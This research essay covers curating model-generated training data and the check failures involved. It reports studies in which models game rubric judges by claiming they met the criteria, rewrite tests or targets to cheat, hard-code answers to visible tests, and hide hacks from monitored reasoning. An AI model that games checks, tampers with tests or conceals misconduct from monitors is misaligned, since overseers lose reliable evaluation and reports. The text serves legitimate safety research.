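A rubric replaces the judge's general impression with specific criteria. For a question about water, for example, one criterion awards ten points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature. A response can earn those points and still contain a falsehood that no criterion covers. A careless judge can also award points to a response that merely claims to meet the criteria.

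Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, observed the second problem on a large scale. They gave a teacher model science questions with the rubric for each, and told it to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. They sampled four answers per question and fine-tuned a smaller model on all of them, without showing it the rubric. The rubric therefore shaped how the teacher wrote the examples, and nobody filtered them afterwards. The researchers then trained the smaller model with RL, using a judge model's rubric scores as the reward. For comparison, they trained another copy by on-policy distillation from a teacher that could see the rubric, then by rubric-based RL.

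After 600 steps of RL, a search for phrases that mentioned the rubric or called the answer correct flagged 75.2% of responses from the model that started with SFT and 1.7% from the model that started with distillation. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the SFT-started model described the derivation as complete, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and added that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response full marks and gave 0.648 to the other model's response, which wrote out actual formulas.

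Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text. The SFT-first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Most of the drop came from the new instructions, and a script that checked the quotations removed only another 0.02.

The claims became common during RL because the judge rewarded them, so SFT alone did not produce the 75.2%. But the distilled model also went through RL against the same kind of judge and rarely made such claims, so the model's starting point before RL mattered too. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance alongside real content, and that the smaller model learned to make these claims during SFT before RL reinforced them.

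That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two starting points differed in other ways, including how varied the model's responses were before RL began. Wang and colleagues also don't report the flagged rate for a model that went straight to RL, which would show how often RL alone leads to this trick.

A second run makes the role of the SFT data look more complicated. This time the teacher's instructions asked for a complete answer that used the rubric and did not mention maximising a score. During RL, the SFT-first model learned a different trick and wrote instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. One response about computer storage told the reader to provide a quantitative example, provided none, and scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of responses as outlines (some may have been legitimate advice), and regrading cut the average score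 from 0.677 to 0.362. Changing the examples seems to have changed which exploit appeared, while the judge's weakness ensured that an exploit would be rewarded.

The size of the damage is less certain. In the paper's main comparison, a second judge, also instructed not to credit empty claims, graded answers to held-out questions from the same collection. It gave the 7-billion-parameter SFT-first model 0.815 and the distilled model 0.829. Such a small gap is hard to reconcile with a score that halves on regrading, unless the second judge was easier to fool or the models had trained for different lengths of time.

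Wang and colleagues also tested rubric scores as an acceptance rule, using health questions. They had the teacher write eight answers to each question, then fine-tuned one model on the four highest-scoring answers and another on the four lowest-scoring. The first model had a small early advantage, but after 300 steps of RL the two scored about the same. The teacher had seen the rubric when writing every answer, so the answers may have differed little in how well they met it.

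### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A wrong answer is less likely to pass a check against an answer key, because claiming to be correct doesn't change whether the number matches. But a candidate can still reach the right number by luck, or through mistakes that cancel out. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) looked for this in Minerva, a Google model trained on technical text, by reading its solutions to 100 competition-style problems, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. About 8% of the solutions with the right final answer had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. At the hardest level the figure was 30%, though it came from fewer than 20 solutions.

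They also looked at problems where only one of 256 attempts reached the right answer, and estimated that about 30% of those correct attempts had faulty reasoning. A developer who draws many candidates and keeps those that match the answer key will collect solutions like these.

Favouring hard problems has a similar effect. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning when the answer is right. It trains repeatedly on easy problems, so Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, tried a version that favoured harder ones. With GPT-4o as the reviewer, this increased the share of examples with flawed reasoning by 9% on average across four datasets.

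In one of those examples, a mailman had 24 pieces of junk mail for a block of six houses. The model misread the question as being about six blocks, but still divided 24 by six and got the correct answer of four. SFT on this example would teach the misreading along with the answer.

Koh and colleagues responded by mixing in easier problems while the model was still weak. Their method had the best accuracy on all six of their benchmarks, so evidently a model can improve despite some flawed reasoning. However, those benchmarks also check only final answers, so they would not detect a decline in the reasoning itself.

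Rao and colleagues measured how the problem grows with the number of attempts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote up to eight responses to each mathematics question, and a program checked the final answers against a key. The researchers grouped the questions by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. Three people with mathematics PhDs reviewed 100 passing responses from each group, without knowing which group a response came from. Two model judges reviewed 1,000 passing responses from each group.

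| Reviewer | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The table gives the share of passing responses that each reviewer judged to be false positives. The mathematicians' figure rises as the formula predicts, but it starts much higher and rises more slowly than it would with a fixed $\epsilon$ of 5%. With 100 responses per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% very probably isn't.

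The model judges found between a quarter and a half as many false positives, even though their instructions were to fail any solution that did not convince them. A developer who uses a model judge to estimate a dataset's precision could therefore greatly overestimate it. The *AdaSTaR* figures may have the same problem, since they rely on GPT-4o. The human figures are also uncertain because only one person read each response, so nobody knows how often two mathematicians would have agreed.

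Some accepted responses were very bad. One problem was to find $a$, the whole-number part of $\sqrt{2}$, and $1/b$, where $b$ is the decimal part. A Llama model calculated $1/b$ as 2.42, considered 8/3, produced strings of unrelated words, and finally answered 2.414. The response passed because this matched the answer key, $\sqrt{2}+1$. The key was also incomplete, since it gave no value for $a$.

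Answer keys can also be wrong, and drawing more candidates makes a match with a wrong key more likely. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of their answer keys with "0" to see how often a model's responses would match the false key. With two attempts per problem, a response matched for 4.3% of samples, and with 16 attempts, for 28.1%. The model and the program were both working normally. The model produced many different answers, and the program kept those that matched the key.

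A developer can test whether a solution's reasoning leads to its answer. Rao and colleagues do this for solutions that a model has corrected with access to the answer key. They delete the final answer, have the model finish from the remaining reasoning, and discard the solution if the answer changes. Without this filter, their trained model's average accuracy fell from 22.2% to 21.0%. The filter probably works best on problems that the model cannot otherwise solve, because on an easy problem the model might reach the right answer whatever reasoning it was given.

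### A strict test and a lenient one

The strongest evidence that selection can work comes from a check on running software. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a one-paragraph description into a complete video game for Godot, a free game engine. They compared a lenient check with a strict one. The lenient check opens and closes the project and passes it if the engine exits normally, even if the engine could not read the game's code. The strict check also requires that the engine report no errors when reading code or loading files. Of 888 candidates from the starting model, 887 passed the lenient check and 73 passed the strict one.

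The starting model was Qwen3-14B after SFT on 111 reference games. In each round, the model wrote eight candidates for each of 111 descriptions. The researchers kept up to two per description that passed the strict check, added them to the reference games, and fine-tuned the original Qwen model on the combined set. They then tested it on 25 descriptions from four genres that were absent from the training data. The share of candidates that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% over three rounds. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, the final figure averaged 43.7%.

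The improvement appeared on all 25 test descriptions. With 32 attempts at each, the starting model produced at least one clean launch for 84% of them, and the final model for all of them. Most of the improvement came from making rare successes common. On four descriptions where the starting model had failed all 32 times, Zhou and colleagues drew 512 more candidates from it and found between 3 and 23 that launched.

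To find out what caused the improvement, they varied only the data they added in the first round.

| Added to the reference games | Test candidates that launch cleanly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| 67 games that passed the strict check | 13.6% |
| 8 games that passed the strict check | 11.3% |
| 67 games that passed the lenient check | 8.6% |
| 67 copies of reference games | 5.6% |

Of the 67 games that passed the lenient check, 54 failed the strict one. Training on all 67 gave no improvement, while training on eight good games did, although the same model had written both sets for the same kinds of description. Training on extra copies of the reference games made the model worse, so the benefit of the eight games did not come simply from training on more working code.

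### The price of a false positive

Zhou and colleagues then measured the effect of precision directly, using programming problems with hidden tests. They built five training sets of 1,300 programs each, all written by a model based on Qwen3-4B. In four sets, they replaced a chosen share of the correct programs with programs that failed at least one test, keeping the mix of problems the same. They trained 23 models on each set and tested them on 470 new problems.

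| Share of programs that were correct | Gain over the starting model (points) | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision, so we can use the earlier formula to estimate how much a check's errors reduce it. If this proportionality holds in other settings, a check with $\epsilon$ at 5% preserves about 95% of the possible gain when half the candidates are correct, and about half of the gain when only 5% are.

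Losing correct candidates barely changed accuracy. For every problem, the researchers hid three quarters of the correct programs in a pool of 48 candidates and filled the same number of places from the rest. Accuracy on new problems changed by −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to +0.63. Replacing a quarter of the accepted programs with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.58 points. False positives do more harm because they teach the model wrong programs, whereas another correct program for the same problem can replace a rejected one.

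This result holds only while every problem keeps its share of places in the training set. In practice, a strict check may leave the hardest problems with no accepted answers. It may also reject some kinds of correct answer more often than others, such as those that use an unusual method the reviewer doesn't recognise, which is a form of curation bias. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Gureja and colleagues in which relaxing a rule that programs must pass every test recovered valuable examples. A model had written the tests in that study, so some correct programs may have failed because the tests were faulty.

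Strict checking also takes more computation. In the first round, 888 candidates yielded only 67 usable games. Drawing more candidates helps only if the check is precise. On the programming problems, going from eight candidates per problem to 32 added 1.62 points when a program had to pass every test. It added no measurable amount under a deliberately poor rule, which accepted only programs that passed at least half the tests but not all of them. That comparison exaggerates the difference between real rules, because no developer would exclude fully correct programs. When Zhou and colleagues accepted those programs too, the strict rule's advantage in a similar comparison shrank from 3.04 points to 0.98.

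The tolerance for lost recall seems to be specific to training on accepted examples, where a wrongly rejected response is just left out. In RL, the algorithm makes that response less likely. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO with a verifier that rejected a quarter of correct programs, and again with one that accepted a quarter of incorrect ones. By the end of training, 60.8% of the first model's responses to training problems were correct, compared with 62.9% for the second and 69.6% for a model trained with an accurate verifier. Results on new problems showed a similar pattern but were too noisy to be conclusive.

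### What the launch check leaves unmeasured

A game can launch without being the game the user asked for. Zhou and colleagues wrote one project with an object that drifts, an object that follows the pointer, and some numbers that change, and submitted it for all 25 test descriptions. It launched cleanly, but a model judge that read the code and the descriptions found that it matched none of the descriptions. The same judge accepted 19 of the 25 reference games.

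The judge also assessed the trained models. Over the three rounds, the number of candidates per 100 that both launched and matched the description rose from 5.0 to 14.4. The launch check had never selected for matching the description, so the improvement is good evidence that the models were learning more than how to pass the check. But among the games that launched, the share that matched the description fell from about 57% to 34%. A developer who looked only at the launch rate would overestimate the improvement, because that rate almost quintupled while the number of games that also did what the user wanted less than tripled.

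A game can launch and match its description but still be dull or impossible to finish, and neither check would show this. The benchmark's official judge, a model that watches the game run, assesses more than these checks do but is easier to fool. Replacing plain coloured blocks with pictures raised the judge's art score by 80% without any change to the game's code, and randomly chosen pictures raised it as much as suitable ones.

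The programming experiment has a different weakness, because it used tests to decide which programs were correct in both training and evaluation. A program that passed for the wrong reason would count as a success both times. The wrong programs that Zhou and colleagues inserted were also ordinary failures, with no particular trick in common. False positives that pass a real check do so because of what the check misses, and they may share a pattern that is easy to learn, as in Countdown-Code, an experiment where solutions that tampered with their tests leaked into the training data. In such cases, false positives could do harm out of proportion to their number.

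### Expert review

Experts can look for problems that no program tests for, but they also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a group of AI models rated videos of teaching, and the researchers planted errors in some of the ratings. Expert reviewers caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

A curator with those rates would have an $\epsilon$ of 56% and a recall of 90%. If half the candidates were correct, 38% of the accepted ones would be wrong. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so an expert checking a proof or a dosage should do better. The mathematicians in Rao and colleagues' study found many flaws that the answer key and both model judges had missed, but their 49% includes only the flaws they noticed.

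Reviewers who notice an error don't always act on it, either. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's rating contained a planted error and in 17% where it was correct. A curation process that excludes only firmly rejected examples would lose most of what these reviewers noticed, so it is safer to reject any example about which a reviewer recorded a doubt.

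Since rejecting some correct answers does little harm, a developer can also require two experts to approve each answer independently. With the *EduPanel* rates, a wrong candidate would then pass 31% of the time and a correct one 81% of the time, which lowers the wrong share of the accepted set from 38% to 28%. This doubles the reading and works less well if the same confident tone misleads both experts. A developer who can't do this for every answer could reserve it for those that took many attempts to find, about half of which Rao and colleagues found to be wrong.

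## Training on the accepted set: what the check did not cover

Once a curator accepts a candidate, SFT trains the model on all of it, summing the loss over every word, even though a test suite may have checked only what a program returned, or an answer key only a single number. If an answer key checked one word of a 400-word solution, each of the other 399 counts as much in training as that one.

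A short calculation shows what this does to the data. Split each response into its reasoning $z$ and its final answer $s$. If the generator writes the pair with probability $p(z,s)$, and the curator looks only at the answer and accepts it with probability $a(s)$, the accepted pairs follow

$$q(z,s)=\frac{p(z,s)\,a(s)}{Z},\qquad\text{so}\qquad q(z\mid s)=p(z\mid s).$$

Selection changes how often each answer appears, but it leaves the reasoning that accompanies a given answer as the generator wrote it. This does little harm if the generator is the model being trained and the prompts are the same, because the model already reasons that way. It matters more when the candidates come from another model, or from the same model under a different prompt or after further training. The same applies to anything else the curator did not judge, such as edits to a test file or patterns that no reader would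 notice.

### A few cheating examples among thousands

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model can either solve a puzzle or tamper with its test. The model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can fill in the blank honestly, or cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers keep the original puzzle, so they can use a short program to identify exactly which passing answers solve it.

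The SFT data consisted of the 15,599 attempts that passed the test, out of about 16,000 collected from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and about 1.2% of the kept attempts (around 187) were cheats. It had not been told to cheat, although it had been warned in the prompt that only a passing test would earn a reward.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained open models with GRPO, with and without prior SFT on this data, and rewarded them for passing the test. Of eight models trained without SFT, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles. SFT changed the outcome for several of those six.

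| Model | Cheating after RL alone | Cheating after SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not learned | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not learned | Over 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B | Not learned | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not learned | Near zero |

A developer who evaluated the models right after SFT would have seen almost no cheating, but the susceptible ones learned to exploit the test within 100 steps of RL. As they did so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B solved fewer puzzles honestly.

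In Zhou and colleagues' programming experiment, the gain from training was proportional to precision, which would make a dataset that is 98.8% correct almost as good as a perfect one. The harm here was much greater than that, probably because the cheats shared a trick that works on every puzzle, and RL rewarded it.

It isn't clear why some models resisted. Khalifa and colleagues suggest differences in size, architecture and earlier training. But they also trained all the weights of the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, while for the larger ones they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The apparent resistance of small models could therefore come partly from the training method. (Llama-3.1-8B resisted even with LoRA.)

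To test whether small models had seen too little cheating, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, replacing honest attempts with cheats to keep the size fixed. A higher share of cheats made all three small models they tested start cheating sooner. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% with every set. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached between 45% and 52%.

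The share of cheats seems to matter more than the number. The 5% set contained 100 cheats, fewer than the full dataset, yet it took Llama-3.2-3B from under 20% to about 80%. The smaller set also gave the model less practice at solving puzzles honestly, which may have contributed. By contrast, a 2025 study of deliberately poisoned data by Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that a roughly constant number of bad examples was enough, regardless of the dataset's size.

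Training on mostly honest data may even have reduced cheating in one model. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time after RL alone, but about 19% of the time when SFT on the 5% set came before RL.

The accepted examples may also have taught a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with SFT and then RL, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with RL alone, always changed the target instead. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

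The habit spread to other tasks in a different form. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the models could see up to three tests, and a judge model looked for solutions written only to pass those tests. One problem asked for the largest divisor of $n$ that is smaller than $n$. Both visible tests used prime numbers, for which the answer is 1, and a trained model wrote a function that always returned 1. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the visible tests, the share written only to pass them rose from 3% before any training to 38% after SFT and RL. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL. Both the puzzle prompt and the HumanEval prompt told the model that only passing the tests would count, so the rates could be lower with a more neutral prompt.

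Removing the cheating examples before SFT fixed the problem for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model hardly cheated at any point in the same RL run and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy tested. A strict instruction not to tamper with the test, added during RL, also suppressed cheating, but the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. Removing the examples required a check on true correctness, though only once and on a fixed dataset. It would not have helped the two models that learned to cheat from RL alone.

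### Honest answers written under a dishonest prompt

Even after a developer removes every cheat, the remaining examples can still reflect how they were produced. In 2025, researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass every test only by treating that case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack. When the system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, 28% of its solutions were hacks.

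The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem and used a judge model to select honest ones. They checked the selection by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When they kept the system prompt in the training data, hacking went down, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

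The reasoning in the accepted examples offers one explanation. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to get around the tests' incorrect expectations, then decided to write the correct logic first. The curator accepted this example because the program was correct. SFT then taught the model to think about the tests this way without being told to, and this sometimes led to a hack.

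Training other OpenAI models on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before the training. For models like these, the honest final answers may have had more influence than the suspect reasoning. But every model hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training on the same examples with it.

The researchers wrote that this is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. They tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and changing the prompt is a large intervention. Developers already use the same procedure, called prompt distillation, to deliberately make a model behave without a prompt as it would with one. Seen that way, it is unsurprising that the encouragement to hack still had some effect after the filter had removed every answer that acted on it.

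Critics also objected to one of the comparisons. The researchers reported that training on honest examples without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. But the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model could have learned to hack only when told to.

Khalifa and colleagues did almost the reverse, using a method called inoculation prompting. They told models during RL that the test had a loophole, and removed that instruction afterwards. The models cheated on nearly every puzzle during training, but hardly ever once the instruction was gone. In both experiments, the prompt shown during training seems to have shaped how the model interpreted the examples.

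The check left out an important test, which is training on the final programs alone, without the reasoning. This would show whether the reasoning caused the increase in hacking, and the researchers agreed that it would be worth doing. If hacking still increased, the cause would have to be in the programs themselves, which a reviewer had already found acceptable.

Developers often write elaborate prompts to obtain good candidates and then leave those prompts out of the training data. *OPD Before RL* did this with its rubrics, and models trained on the resulting answers later learned to claim they had met criteria that they had not met. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the generating prompt in the training data, or by using one that would be acceptable in ordinary use.

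### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The reasoning in the GPT-4o-mini experiment contained words that a reader could object to. But in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that traits can also pass through data with no visible connection to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts as the same model without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names cats.

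No curator could catch this by reading the accepted examples, because they are valid lists of numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with somewhat larger effects for some animals.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that push it towards some behaviour. An instruction to love cats moves the teacher in such a direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure can predict those numbers better by moving in the same direction, and so it also acquires the love of cats. Consistent with this account, some traits, such as a fondness for raccoons or giraffes, did not appear when the researchers applied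 the vector directly, and students did not learn them from numbers either.

The explanation also implies that the teacher and student should share a base model, the pretrained model from which both were made. A direction taken from one model improved predictions of that model's outputs more reliably than predictions of another model's.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the point with a skill instead of a preference. It trained a teacher model from the Qwen family to count letters in words, had it answer general instructions, and fine-tuned a student, the original model, on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 points, and by 32.5 points when training changed only one type of layer in both models. Students trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions did not improve. Training on the skilled teacher's answers also did not improve Nemotron, a model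 from another family, which scored 9.8% before and 9.5% after.

A teacher model's traits can transfer to a student even when the two have different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%. The paper also cites work in which a teacher's influence crossed between model families through ordinary language, which is closer than number lists to what most accepted-example datasets contain.

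Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile in open models. It depended on LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where training changes only the narrow matrices $A$ and $B$, and $\alpha$ scales the change. The rank $r$ sets how much the update can express. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Students learned to prefer cats most strongly at rank 8, and eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. At much lower or higher ranks the effect weakened, and when the researchers trained all the weights it disappeared.

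The preference also depended on the prompt. In one test, a Qwen student trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, and in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. The preference was attached to words that appeared in both training and testing, above all the name "Qwen" in the prompt. When neither training nor testing used a system prompt, the preference could attach to the formatting tokens that mark chat turns.

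These limits make subliminal learning less alarming for a developer who trains all of a model's weights, but some uncertainty remains. Cloud and colleagues got strong, consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it trains those models. Nief and colleagues studied mainly simple preferences and used 10,000 examples per dataset, a hundredth as many as the Llama student was trained on.

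Accepted-example recipes can easily meet the shared-base condition. If a developer runs RL on a model, filters its outputs and fine-tunes the original model on them, the generator and student share a base. A habit that the generator picked up during RL could then pass to the student through unrelated examples. The experiments with animals and letter counting show that this is possible in principle, but not how often a tendency to exploit tests spreads this way in an ordinary recipe.

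### Filtering the reasoning as well

A developer might respond by having the curator check the reasoning as well as the answer. This should help most when the misconduct is explicit, because a trace that includes a plan to override the test is easy to reject. In *Countdown-Code*, however, simply comparing the files before and after would catch the same cheats without reading any reasoning.

GPT-4o-mini's honest answers would be harder to filter. Rejecting every example that mentions a test would discard half the data, including cases where the model identified a test as wrong and wrote a correct program anyway, which is what a user would want. One of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in other models. Filtering the reasoning does nothing against subliminal learning, since there may be no suspicious reasoning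 to reject.

Pressure on the reasoning may also make misconduct harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), measures this effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had also affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

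If the total number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks then rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where rewards were assigned without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) had seen a similar pattern at OpenAI, where a model first cheated openly and later, under stronger optimisation, hid its intentions while still cheating at a high rate.

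A filter on accepted examples is only partly comparable to such a penalty. In RL, a model that hacks without mentioning it gets the reward and avoids the penalty, so training makes silent hacks more common. A filter selects once from a fixed set of candidates, so it can't create silent hacks.

Suppose 1,000 candidates pass the tests, 100 of them are hacks, and 11 of those hacks are silent. A filter that rejects only the 89 openly mentioned hacks leaves 911 examples. Hacks fall from 10% of the set to 1.2%, while silent hacks rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%. The filter clearly improves the set, whereas Google's penalty coincided with an increase in overall hacking.

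Still, the filter and the penalty both favour hacking that the reasoning does not reveal. All the hacks left in the filtered set are silent, and they make up about the same share of the data as the cheats that *Countdown-Code* found sufficient to cause trouble later. Sampling new candidates from the trained model and filtering them again would also bring the method closer to RL.

The filter works less well if the generator's earlier training penalised its reasoning. If 36 of every 100 hacks were silent, the same filter would leave hacks in 3.8% of the set, more than three times as many. A developer who plans to filter on reasoning therefore has a strong reason not to penalise the generator's reasoning. To catch silent hacks, the developer also needs to check the work itself, such as by comparing files for tampering or running tests that the model has never seen.

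## Feeding accepted outputs into later rounds

Developers often train a model in repeated rounds. In each round, they fine-tune the model on its accepted outputs, draw new candidates from it and filter them for the next round. A preference that barely changes the data in one round can dominate it after several, because each round starts from the outputs accepted in the previous one.

### Ten rounds of a mild preference

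Suppose 20% of a model's outputs have a style feature, such as a closing list of tips, that makes them neither better nor worse. The curator accepts 60% of outputs with the feature and 50% of those without it. Out of 1,000 candidates, 120 of the 200 with the feature pass, and 400 of the 800 without it. The feature is in 120 of the 520 accepted examples, or 23.1%. If the fine-tuned model reproduces that share, the next round starts at 23.1% instead of 20%.

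Each round multiplies the odds of the feature by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After $t$ rounds, the share of outputs with the feature, $s_t$, satisfies

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}=0.25\times1.2^{\,t}.$$

After ten rounds the feature is in 61% of outputs, and after twenty it is in 91%. Over the first ten rounds the overall acceptance rate rises from 52% to 56%. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see what looks like slow, steady improvement, although quality has not changed.

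The same reasoning applies to any curator who accepts output $y$ with a fixed probability $a(y)$. After $t$ rounds, the model's distribution is proportional to $p_0(y)\,a(y)^t$, where $p_0$ is the original model. One round matches KL-penalised RL with a reward of $\log a(y)$ and a KL weight of 1. $t$ rounds match RL with the same reward and a KL weight of $1/t$, so each extra round weakens the penalty that keeps the model close to $p_0$.

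Best-of-$n$ compounds even faster. If the fine-tuned model exactly reproduces the best-of-four distribution, the best of four draws from it is equivalent to the best of sixteen draws from the original model, and five such rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024. In the earlier example of a scoring bug that one candidate in a thousand triggers, choosing from 1,000 candidates gave worse results than choosing from 16. Five rounds of best-of-four would reach that point with only 20 candidates per prompt. The bug would have to appear in an early round, but with 10,000 prompts, about 40 of the first round's candidates would trigger it. Repeating the cycle therefore removes most of the protection that a single round gets from the compute needed to draw many candidates.

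If a program always gives the same output the same verdict, however, $a(y)$ is 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. A model that learned perfectly would change in the first round and then stop, because all its outputs would pass. Real models learn imperfectly, so further rounds can still help, as they did over three rounds of Zhou and colleagues' launch check. But selection weakens as the pass rate rises. If the acceptance rates in the first example rose to 98% and 97%, each round would multiply the odds by only 1.01. Best-of-$n$ continues to favor higher-scoring outputs for as long as the scores differ, since it always ranks some candidate first.

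### Repeated choice among several candidates

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a curator who picks one of $K$ candidates, as people do when an image generator offers four pictures and they enlarge one. In their model, the chance of picking candidate $x_k$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}},$$

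where $r$ measures how much the curator likes an output. The better-liked candidate usually wins, but not always. The next model trains only on the winners.

As $K$ grows, the next model's distribution approaches $p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$, rescaled to sum to 1. This is the earlier result with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of the acceptance probability, and Ferbach and colleagues likewise conclude that $t$ rounds are equivalent to RLHF with a KL weight of $1/t$. With fewer candidates, the distribution changes more slowly, because no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of $K$ per round. If $e^{r}$ is 1.2 times as high for outputs with the style feature, choosing between two candidates raises the feature's share of outputs from 20% to about 38% in ten rounds, compared with 61% in the limit of many candidates.

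They also prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the original model's outputs can earn. The model therefore keeps changing as long as the curator likes some of its outputs more than others. In the end it produces only outputs with the highest reward, in the same proportions to one another as in the original model. Outputs that the curator liked only slightly less disappear too.

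The experiments used synthetic points and images, but no text. In the image experiments, a model generated 50,000 pictures per round and trained on 2,500 of them, selected using a classifier that recognises ten kinds of object. When the reward favoured pictures classified as aeroplanes, aeroplanes dominated within ten rounds. Another run rewarded pictures that were classified with high confidence, whatever they showed. This reward didn't explicitly favour any kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, so the mix became steadily more uneven. A judge model that rewards clear answers could similarly reduce the share of examples on topics where clear answers are harder to give.

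The theory assumes that the curator's taste never changes and that each model learns its training data exactly. It also doesn't distinguish between good and bad tastes. Repeated curation improves the model if $r$ measures what the developer wants, but if $r$ includes a small bonus for something irrelevant, that bonus compounds too.

### Convergence to what the verifier believes

A curator can also have a particular answer in mind, and accept whatever comes close to it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this case with linear regression, where a model estimates unknown parameters $\theta^*$ from noisy data. The verifier has its own belief about the parameters, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated data point $(x,y)$ if

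$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\|x\|+\sigma_c.$$

The radius $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise.

Filtering can help at first. A model trained on little data has noisy estimates, and discarding implausible outputs reduces the noise. It also pulls the estimates towards the verifier's errors, so the first round improves the model only if those errors are small enough. Over $k$ rounds, Yi and colleagues prove that

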